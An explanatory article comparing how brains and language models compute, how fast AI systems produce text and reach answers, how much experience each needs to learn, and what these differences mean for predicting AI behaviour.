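# How machine intelligence differs from human thought, and what that means for predicting AI behaviour

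## What is being compared, and why would a machine mind differ from a human one?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computers to do things that take thought when people do them, such as holding a conversation, playing a board game or proving a theorem. Researchers have compared it with human thought since the first electronic computers. The comparison matters for prediction because people predict one another largely by assuming that other minds work like their own. They expect that someone who can explain a rule can probably apply it, and that someone who has worked all night will make mistakes. Whether this assumption works for a machine depends on how closely the machine resembles a person, and in which respects.

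Most of the machines being compared with humans today are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and its design is loosely based on the brain.

### How a brain computes

The brain computes with cells called neurons. When enough signals from other neurons arrive close together, a neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. Spikes are all about the same size, so the information is in how often and when they occur. When a spike reaches the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, it releases chemicals that the next cell converts back into an electrical signal.

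The Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo writes in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018) that a neuron has on average roughly 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing connections, and that a human brain has around 100 trillion connections in total. The number of neurons is less certain than the precise figure usually given, 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four male brains, compared it with a study of five female brains that used the same technique, and found that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

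The brain's many connections let it do many things at once. When a tennis player returns a serve, circuits in the retina compute the ball's position, direction and speed in parallel, and the motor cortex then controls the legs, trunk and arm together. Averaging the signals of many neurons also reduces the effect of their noise. Luo calculates that if 100 neurons each represent a quantity with a precision of about one part in 100, their average is precise to about one part in 1,000.

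A brain learns mainly by changing how strongly its neurons affect one another. The psychologist Donald Hebb first stated this idea formally. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* lists supporting experiments in which synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia* changed after the animal formed a memory, and others in which certain patterns of activity strengthened or weakened synapses for a long time. In *Synaptic Plasticity and the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory*, Panuccio, Petrosini and Berretta (2026) describe such change as the main cellular basis of learning, but add that other cells, including immune cells, help regulate it. Learning and acting happen together in the same tissue. In *From Observation to Intervention*, a comparison of memory in brains and language models, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) report that some human neurons begin responding to a new pairing of person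 and place after very few exposures.

### How a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recombines the numbers, partly by drawing in information from other tokens in the text. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the sampling rule usually involves chance, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

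The parameters, which are values set by training, determine what the layers do to the numbers. For example, the *Kimi K3* (2026) report describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. The model card lists 93 layers.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts token after token of a huge body of mostly human text. Every prediction incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is almost 0 when *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The network learns things like the rules of grammar and the capital of Peru without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict.

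Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and reward it for outputs that human raters prefer or that solve a set task. This training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore rejects the idea that post-training only adds a polite filter over an unchanged model.

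After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, which is perhaps the plainest difference from a brain. During a conversation the model can draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In Kimi K3 the window holds a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its window (in-context learning), but once the text is gone the model is exactly as it was. Products often add a separate store of notes or documents. If a user corrects an assistant on Monday and the correction still holds on Tuesday, the product has most likely saved a note and pasted it back into the context window.

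Brains and language models are broadly similar in that both carry out very many simple operations and store learning as changes in the strength of connections. But Salehjahromi and colleagues warn against matching part to part. Helping a model retrieve a fact does not make a component equivalent to the hippocampus, the brain structure most closely tied to forming memories, and the order of a model's layers does not correspond to a sequence of moments in the brain.

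### Why expect a difference?

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose design still underlies most computers, made an early and influential comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*. He prepared it as a lecture series for Yale in 1956 but was too ill to deliver it, and MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* records that the unfinished manuscript was published in 1958, after his death. Von Neumann estimated that the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day worked some 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, but that neurons needed 100 million to a billion times less space and energy. Because neurons are slow but small and use little energy, they are better suited to doing many things at once, while the faster, bulkier machine parts are better suited to doing things in sequence.

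Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so an engineer cannot always convert a serial procedure into a parallel one, and a procedure that suits one kind of hardware may not suit the other at all. Von Neumann therefore expected brains and computers to differ widely in logical organisation as well as speed.

Part of that contrast no longer holds. Luo pointed out in 2018 that engineers had adopted both parallel processing and adjustable connection strengths. A language model processes the tokens of its input in parallel within each layer, but it still runs its layers one after another and writes one token at a time.

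The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the comparison further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with ten advantages that he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Five of the advantages lie in hardware:

- faster computing elements
- faster communication between the parts
- room for many more elements
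- larger storage, for both working and long-term memory
- greater reliability and a longer working life, with the option of adding sensors

The other five lie in software:

- editing, since changing a program is easier than changing a brain
- copying, as fast as there is hardware to run the copies
- shared goals among identical copies, which would avoid the quarrels of human groups
- shared memories, by exchange of data files
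- new special-purpose modules, which could do for programming or engineering what evolution did for human vision

The hardware items would mostly give a machine more of what people already have. Several of the software items have no human equivalent, since people can't duplicate a colleague or copy a friend's memory of an afternoon into their own mind.

Bostrom was writing about digital minds in general, and not everything he lists applies to language models. Copying does, because a model is a file. Editing applies only partly. Researchers can find and rewrite a single factual association inside a model, as Salehjahromi and colleagues report, but nobody has yet shown how to delete one from a model or a brain without disturbing related knowledge.

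Hardware and software advantages help predict what a machine could do much more than what it would tend to do. On tendencies, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *The space of minds*, a short essay of November 2025, that the most important difference between animals and language models is what each was optimised for. He grants that models also differ from animals in their material, in how they learn, and in running from fixed parameters. Natural selection shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world and to handle allies and rivals, which left them with fear, anger and a drive for status. Language models were shaped by pressure to imitate human text, then to collect rewards on set tasks, and then to please large numbers of users.

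The essay is a practitioner's sketch and reports no measurements, but it explains why the case is hard to settle by reflection alone. The new optimisation pressures are unlike those on any animal, while the raw material is almost entirely human. In an interview quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy called the results "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, and said developers could make them more animal-like over time.

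### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about all this tend to slide between three different claims.

- **Possibility:** could a machine mind differ greatly from a human one?
- **Present systems:** do the systems that people use now differ greatly from humans, and in what?
- **Prediction:** if they do differ, does the difference stop people from predicting what they will do?

Bostrom's list describes what is possible, so every item could be right without settling how today's assistants behave. How much current systems differ from humans depends on what is compared. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) holds that current models differ significantly from brains in how they implement their abilities, and that small disturbances that barely affect people can impair a model's performance. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues,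 2025) used brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook, fitted a linear mapping between the recordings and each layer of 22 language models, and found a partial match. These findings are compatible because a fitted correlation can show that two systems carry some of the same information in a similar order even if their mechanisms differ.

It's easy to conclude wrongly that a model's behaviour must be alien because its machinery is unlike a brain, or that its natural conversation comes from a person-like subject with stable beliefs and feelings. Lin treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as two halves of one misconception.

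DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can be unlike people and still predictable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the program, reported that it came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. A spectator who guessed its moves by asking what a strong human would play could expect to be wrong at times. But match results could be predicted from ratings on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, 4,858. The standard formula turns that gap into about 87 expected wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. The forecast needed only a record of past results and no theory of how either program thinks, though it would not have helped predict the next move.

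### Learning from people and learning from reward

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, whereas a language model learns from human text. This difference matters a great deal for how humanlike each system is. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was likely to win. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so the training procedure adjusted the network to match the search and to predict the actual winner. The improved network then guided the next round of search. The program played 4.9 million games this way in about three days, and the only reward was for winning.

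Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in a collection of expert human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

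The Go program's play was qualitatively different from human play, but not in every respect. After three hours of training it was capturing stones greedily, much as a human beginner does, and it later rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. Presumably some ideas work well in Go whoever is playing. But the program learned things in an odd order. Ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn, came much later in its training.

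Chess shows more clearly what the human data contribute. *Deep Blue*, the early champion program, relied on hand-coded rules and extensive search, while AlphaZero, the chess-playing relative of AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play, as *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) recounts. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) built a program called Maia by taking AlphaZero's general design and replacing the self-play games with games between human amateurs and other rated players. Maia's lowest score was 46 per cent of moves predicted correctly, when a version trained on players rated 1900 was tested on players rated 1100. That equals the best score that any version of the strong engines Stockfish and Leela reached at any human skill level in the tests. The paper also found that adding the look-ahead search that is crucial to AlphaZero's strength made Maia worse at predicting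 human moves.

So networks built in much the same way can differ in how human their play is, depending on what they learned from. Chess moves are only a small part of behaviour, and 46 per cent accuracy still means that most moves were predicted wrongly. But the result gives some reason to expect that a system trained on human text will pick up human patterns that training by reward alone would not encourage.

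Language models fall only partly on the human side of this line, because pre-training teaches them to imitate people but post-training adds reward. Kimi K3's post-training, for example, included reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on general, coding and agent tasks. The original AlphaGo followed a similar order. It first learned to predict expert human moves and then improved through self-play. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played Move 37, which Lin describes as effective but vanishingly unlikely for a professional, so starting from human moves had not kept it within human habits. The argument from human training data is therefore strongest for what a model learned in pre-training, and weaker for skills that later training shaped by rewarding results.

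## Does a machine think faster than a person?

In von Neumann's day machine parts already worked at least 10,000 times faster than neurons, and transistors have become far faster since then while neurons have not. This gap alone doesn't show that a computer running the right program would think thousands of times faster than a person, because the speed of a part is a poor guide to how long the whole system takes to reach an answer. Much of the disagreement about machine speed comes from confusing the speed of the parts with the speed of the system.

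Serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that depend on one another, is different from throughput, which is the total work it does per second. Fifty cooks in a kitchen can make hundreds of dinners in an evening, but they can't make a three-hour stew cook any faster.

### The 10,000-times argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, put a number on the difference in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, spells out the reasoning. Transistors switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times. Suppose that a computer needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike. Taking a billion operations a second, the sum is:

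1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

On these assumptions, a digital mind could have human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human. If the right figure for neurons were 1,000 spikes a second, the estimate would fall to 1,000 times.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 1,000 operations cover only the information that a spike passes on, not a simulation of the neuron down to its chemistry. The figure also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in series, because biology tends to compute in parallel.

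The words "in series" are important here. Some critics objected that a neuron with 1,000 incoming connections does at least 1,000 small calculations per spike, and that each of these takes many transistors. That is true, but it mostly concerns the total amount of work, which a circuit with much more silicon could do in hardly more time. It could do 1,000 multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, leaving 500 numbers, then 250, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds of addition.

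So the arithmetic is reasonable as a rough bound on what transistors allow, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares present it. It doesn't estimate how fast ChatGPT thinks. By "existing hardware" they mean existing transistors, and nobody has arranged those into a machine that does what a brain does.

### Erdil's latency calculation

The objection to this reasoning predates the book. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) calculated how long GPUs, the chips that run most language models, must take to produce one token.

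1. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a single tick accomplishes very little. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
2. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which combines the numbers for each token with a large grid of parameters. Because the small delays add up, an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for any matrix multiplication at all. One that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
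3. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. That makes 200 in sequence.
4. Multiplying 200 by 100 microseconds gives 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The limit applies to a single text. In the same 20 milliseconds, a GPU can also work on many other users' texts, which raises throughput but does not finish any one answer sooner.

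Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a figure of 238 words a minute for reading non-fiction, or about 4 words a second. Fifty tokens a second, which Erdil described as not too far from human reading speed, is about 37 words a second, or about nine times as fast. That advantage is still much smaller than 10,000-fold.

Erdil also compared total computing power. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, but uses 20 watts where the chip uses 700. Language models in 2024 needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and recommended comparing throughput instead.

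That last step seems too strong. The 10¹⁵ figure is an estimate of activity inside a brain, and no person can direct that activity into writing 1,000 tokens a second. We can learn something about each system's resources by comparing internal operations, but not much about when either will finish a task.

In the discussion under the post, Erdil agreed that models write roughly 20 times faster than people. Erdil's better argument is that anyone can make a model faster by making it worse, for example by removing layers. GPT-3.5 produced tokens more quickly than its successor GPT-4, but GPT-4 was the better choice for a hard problem. A machine that matches people in skill can also be slower than they are. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play like the best humans only if they had far more time. Deep Blue, about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer.

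One sensible approach is to compare times only on tasks that both the person and the machine can do, because a model that cannot solve a problem has no solution time to compare.

### Replies from heat and from custom chips

One of Erdil's readers used power density, the heat given off per unit of volume, to defend the comparison of clock rates. A high-end processor produces about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A brain produces about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Engineers usually use extra power to run the clock faster until heat stops them. Chips are already close to that limit, while the brain's power density is 100,000 times lower, so anyone who worked out how to run the brain's computations on silicon could probably run them much faster than the brain does.

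The argument assumes that those computations can be run on silicon, which nobody knows how to do. A much faster mind might also need much more power, because a slow system with a very large memory may be the best use of 20 watts.

Another reader, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the engineer estimated that it could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that the clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer suggested spreading the multipliers over thousands of chips connected by optical links, but conceded that nobody would build it this way, because the same silicon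 earns more as slower hardware shared among many users.

The Canadian company Taalas has since built something similar, on a far smaller scale. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* describes a chip with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired into it. The chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Each token therefore takes about 59 microseconds, and since the model has 32 layers, each layer takes less than 2 microseconds. Erdil's A100 needed more than twice as long for its smallest multiplication.

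Taalas gave up some quality by storing each parameter in only 3 or 6 bits. The model is also small, with 8 billion parameters, and Willison dates it to July 2024. Bajic acknowledges that it is not among the most advanced models.

### What lifted the 2024 figure

Large models have sped up as well, though by less. In October 2024 Willison recorded 2,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model running on chips made by Cerebras. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a coding model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second, and nine days later an OpenAI employee said its speed was above 1,200.

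Memory explains a good part of this. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the parameters that the token uses, and a GPU keeps most of them in separate memory chips. According to *Cerebras*, an explainer on the company, this reading limits the speed of token-by-token generation more than the arithmetic does. Memory on the processor is roughly 1,000 times faster for individual lookups, but it is bulky and expensive. To fit more of it on a chip, Cerebras makes one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. The chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory on it.

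Software has achieved much of the same speedup without unusual chips. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports 1,000 to 1,200 tokens a second from a model with a trillion parameters, on a single machine with eight ordinary GPUs. Xiaomi's engineers stored most of the parameters in 4 bits each, so the chips had less data to read. They also removed the pauses between operations, which matter when each operation lasts only microseconds.

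Another technique, speculative decoding, lets a large model produce several tokens at a time instead of one. A small, quick model predicts the next eight tokens, and the large model checks all eight in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The check is designed to give the final text the same statistical pattern as text the large model writes alone. Each check kept an average of 6.3 tokens on programming tasks, 4.3 when the model was working as an agent, and fewer still in open-ended conversation.

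At 6.3 tokens per pass, the large model needs only about 160 passes a second to produce 1,000 tokens a second, so each pass takes about 6 milliseconds. That is roughly three times as fast as Erdil calculated, and the rest of the gain comes from guessing ahead.

Erdil's own figures also allow for faster output. The 100 microseconds per multiplication was the time needed to keep an A100 well occupied. At the chip's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second if nothing else adds delay. But most of the chip would be idle, so each token would cost more. The figure of 50 tokens a second is therefore better understood as an estimate of economical speed than as a physical limit.

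Read that way, it has held up rather well. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) measured Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at about 57 tokens a second and Gemini 4 Neon at about 110.

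The table compares these speeds with speech. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second. A model writing 1,000 tokens a second produces about 750 words a second, 300 times as many.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large model, 2024 estimate | 50 | 15 | Erdil |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | about 57 | 17 | Artificial Analysis |
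| Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | about 110 | 33 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August 2026 | up to 750 | 225 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February 2026 | over 1,000 | 300 | OpenAI |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed, June 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 300 to 360 | Xiaomi |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip, February 2026 | 17,000 | 5,100 | Bajic |

Most of these figures come from companies selling the service, and several are maximums. But independent testing has found similar speeds for some fast models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists Mercury 2, from Inception Labs, at 939 tokens a second.

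Erdil's trade-off between quality and speed still applies to these systems. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and when Willison asked both for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, the larger model took much longer and drew a much better pelican. But buyers can now also pay more to run the same model faster. Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on Cerebras's website, Er (2026) says that Ultrafast mode does not reduce quality. Fast modes also no longer depend on special chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model runs at up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia's GPUs.

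Speeds will probably keep rising. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a goal of 3,000 tokens a second for one cloud service. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists other possible gains, including larger vocabularies that pack more text into each token, programming languages designed for models to write, and hotter, faster chips. The essay suggests that a programming job that took a fast system 1.5 seconds might eventually take 10 milliseconds. This is a guess based on combining several improvements that nobody has tested together.

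### Why words per second is not thought per second

The ratio of 300 compares how fast a machine writes with how fast a person talks, but people do much of their thinking without words. A person can recognise an old friend in a photograph in under a second, though the problem is a hard one. A language model may write thousands of tokens while working on a puzzle whose answer a person sees at once. If the person needs two seconds and the model writes 4,000 tokens, the model is slower even at 1,000 tokens a second, and at Carbon's 57 tokens a second it would take more than a minute.

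Judging speed by the length of the output can also make a model seem slower than it is. A mathematician may spend an afternoon on a proof and write down ten lines. A model that reaches the same proof in a few minutes is far quicker, even if it generates 50,000 tokens. The relevant measure is the time each takes to reach an answer of the same quality.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model Neon took about 21 minutes per task and the model Carbon about 36. If Neon spent all of that time generating text, it wrote around 139,000 tokens per task, or more than 100,000 words, which a person would need over 11 hours to say aloud. Neon wrote nearly twice as fast as Carbon but took only about 40 per cent less time, partly because it used some 15 per cent more tokens.

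A developer can also use extra speed to improve the answer rather than to finish sooner. Xiaomi suggests running dozens of lines of reasoning in the same time and choosing the best. A faster model may then take as long as before, so its token rate alone would be a poor predictor of when it will reply.

### Ten bits per second

Information theory measures information in bits, a unit that does not depend on words. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 bits can pick out one item from about a million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits a second.

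One way to estimate how fast a person thinks is to ask how many different actions they could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they can't anticipate.

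The limit might be how fast people can move their fingers. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube before turning it, so the two stages can be timed separately. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, at a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Memory contests gave similar results. The record for memorising the order of a pack of cards works out at about 18 bits a second, and the record for strings of binary digits at about 5.

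The senses take in far more than the 10 bits a second of human behaviour. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has some 6 million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, 100 million times the rate of behaviour, and have no explanation for the gap. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a person's behaviour.

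These numbers are rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second to as many as 50, for recognising objects, and it lists 13 for following English speech but 39 for speech across 17 languages. Xie and Alanwar, who review the same evidence, consider such estimates accurate to about a factor of ten. That is accurate enough here, because the gap between senses and behaviour is much larger.

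The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Someone crossing a rocky beach adjusts dozens of muscles at every step without thinking about it, and almost none of this counts towards the 10 bits. In the typing example, Zheng and Meister deliberately treat small differences in how hard a finger strikes a key as noise. They also distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast streams of sensation and movement, from an "inner" brain, which makes the few choices needed to direct behaviour. The objection is a good reason not to call 10 bits a second the speed of the brain, but it doesn't undermine the figure as an estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices one after another.

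The calculation used for the typist gives about 3.75 bits per token for a machine, so a model writing 1,000 tokens a second produces around 3,750 bits a second, and one writing 57 tokens a second produces around 200. Machines therefore produce text faster than people, but these figures don't measure tasks like crossing a rocky beach, where the human brain handles a great deal of information very quickly.

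### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A widely quoted statistic from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also causes confusion. METR reports a "time horizon" for each model in minutes or hours, which is easily mistaken for how long the model works or how quickly it finishes.

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then having the model attempt the same tasks. Its researchers fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long each task took the people. The time horizon is usually the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent. A model with a time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself might need ten minutes or ten hours.

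The hours therefore measure difficulty, not running time. OpenAI means running time when it says that its models can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. A model could run for a week on a task that an expert would finish in a day.

### What speed changes for prediction

A model running on faster hardware does the same calculations with the same parameters in less time, so it does not cut corners and make more mistakes as a person would if they had to work ten times faster. A fast mode may cause more mistakes if the company gets the speed by using a smaller model or storing the parameters less precisely. To predict the effect of a fast mode, one needs to know how the provider made it fast.

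A faster AI agent does more between human checks. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens for each decision and a supervisor checks on it every hour. At 57 tokens a second, the agent makes at most about 410 decisions between checks, and at 750 it makes 5,400. If one decision in a thousand is bad at either speed, the supervisor can expect a mistake every two or three hours from the slower agent and an average of more than five per check from the faster one. Hourly checks therefore catch problems much later in the faster agent's work, and later decisions may already have built on an early mistake.

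Speed can also decide a contest between otherwise equal opponents, or even let the less intelligent one win. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors by using a high-speed camera to detect which shape the human is forming, then making the shape that beats it. In financial trading, a slight speed advantage can be enough to win most trades. To predict these results, we need to know how quickly each side can react, but very little about how either one reasons.

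Most work is less self-contained than that, and a faster model doesn't speed up the steps that happen outside it. OpenAI's estimate of how long Codex-Spark takes over a task is the sum of the time spent reading the input, writing the output, running tools and sending data over the network. Suppose a job consists of ten minutes of writing and ten minutes of running tests. Making the model 14 times faster cuts the writing to about 43 seconds, but the tests still take ten minutes. The whole job then takes almost 11 minutes, which is less than twice as fast, and no further increase in the model's speed could bring it below ten.

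OpenAI reports that its researchers used to start batches of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and now see this turning into several rounds a day. This speedup should be possible when the model's own searching and summarising takes up most of the night. When the delay comes from the experiment itself, such as waiting for cells to grow or patients to report back, a forecast should start from how long that takes.

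## Does a machine need more experience to learn the same thing?

A machine that works quickly may still need far more experience than a person to learn the same thing. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If two people speak French equally well and one has heard a tenth as much of it, that person was ten times as sample-efficient. Sample efficiency doesn't depend on how many hours the learning took or how much computation the learner did on each example.

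### Counting the words

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues made day-long recordings of young American children and reported in 2017 that the adults near a child spoke about 12,300 words a day on average, or 4.5 million a year. Researchers commonly allow for 2 to 7 million a year. At the top of that range, a child has heard 84 million words by the age of twelve, so the usual round figure of 100 million by early adolescence is generous.

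On the machine side, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives trillions of words as typical for current models. Most leading companies keep the exact totals to themselves, but Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen3, a model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, so the ratio is:

27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 270,000

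At 7 million words a year, a person would need almost 4 million years to hear that much.

The best-known comparison comes from the psychologist Michael Frank. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, gave a wider range, from three or four orders of magnitude to as many as six, depending on the model and the child's age. For example, Qwen3 was trained on about a million times as much language as a five-year-old who has heard 25 million words.

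These ratios compare how much each learner received, which may be much more than it needed. Qwen3's text covered 119 languages and dialects, along with computer code and a great deal of science. A twelve-year-old usually knows one or two languages and little about specialist subjects such as contract law. But the child's input is harder to learn from, because speech is continuous sound with no spaces between the words. To find out how much text a model needs to match a child's command of language, researchers can train one on only as much language as a child receives.

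### Training on a child's share

The BabyLM Challenge has done this as a competition since 2023. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, teams in the "Strict" track train a model on fewer than 100 million words, and teams in the "Strict-Small" track on fewer than 10 million. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simplified encyclopedia articles. Other tracks add pictures, several languages, or a larger model that the small one can interact with.

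One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Most of the sentences are new to the model, so it can't pass by recalling them.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning small models in the first round scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented the text in order of difficulty, as parents and schools do, but this mostly didn't help. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. With 100 million words of training text, it got about 86 per cent of the BLiMP pairs right, while an individual human judge agrees with the expected answer about 89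 per cent of the time.

But GPT-BERT scored only about 58 per cent on a test of basic facts about objects, people and places, where guessing would have earned 50. None of the entries in that year's picture-and-text track beat the organisers' baseline models.

The winners also needed a lot of computing. Some went over their small collections hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. After the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the amount of computing and the score, and in 2025 they limited every team to ten passes over the data. Some entries still beat the best methods of earlier years. So a model can learn most English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and the enormous training sets of commercial models are mainly needed for other things. This doesn't show that the model learns as a child does, because repeated reading makes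 up for part of what it lacks.

### A camera on a child's head

Children also see what people are talking about. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University, tested how much that could help. A boy in Australia wore a small camera on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers extracted 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking life.

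They then trained a neural network to match frames with words. The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment and less similar otherwise. The data had no labels showing which object a word referred to. They tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures of the child's surroundings. It picked the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67 per cent on the same test.

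This is good evidence that simple association can teach a learner some word meanings from a small and messy sample of real life. But the words in the test were mostly names of things, and the network was given transcripts, whereas the boy had to pick words out of speech. A toddler who knows the word "ball" can recognise one in a shop, but the network's accuracy fell to about 35 per cent when the pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds instead of scenes from the boy's home.

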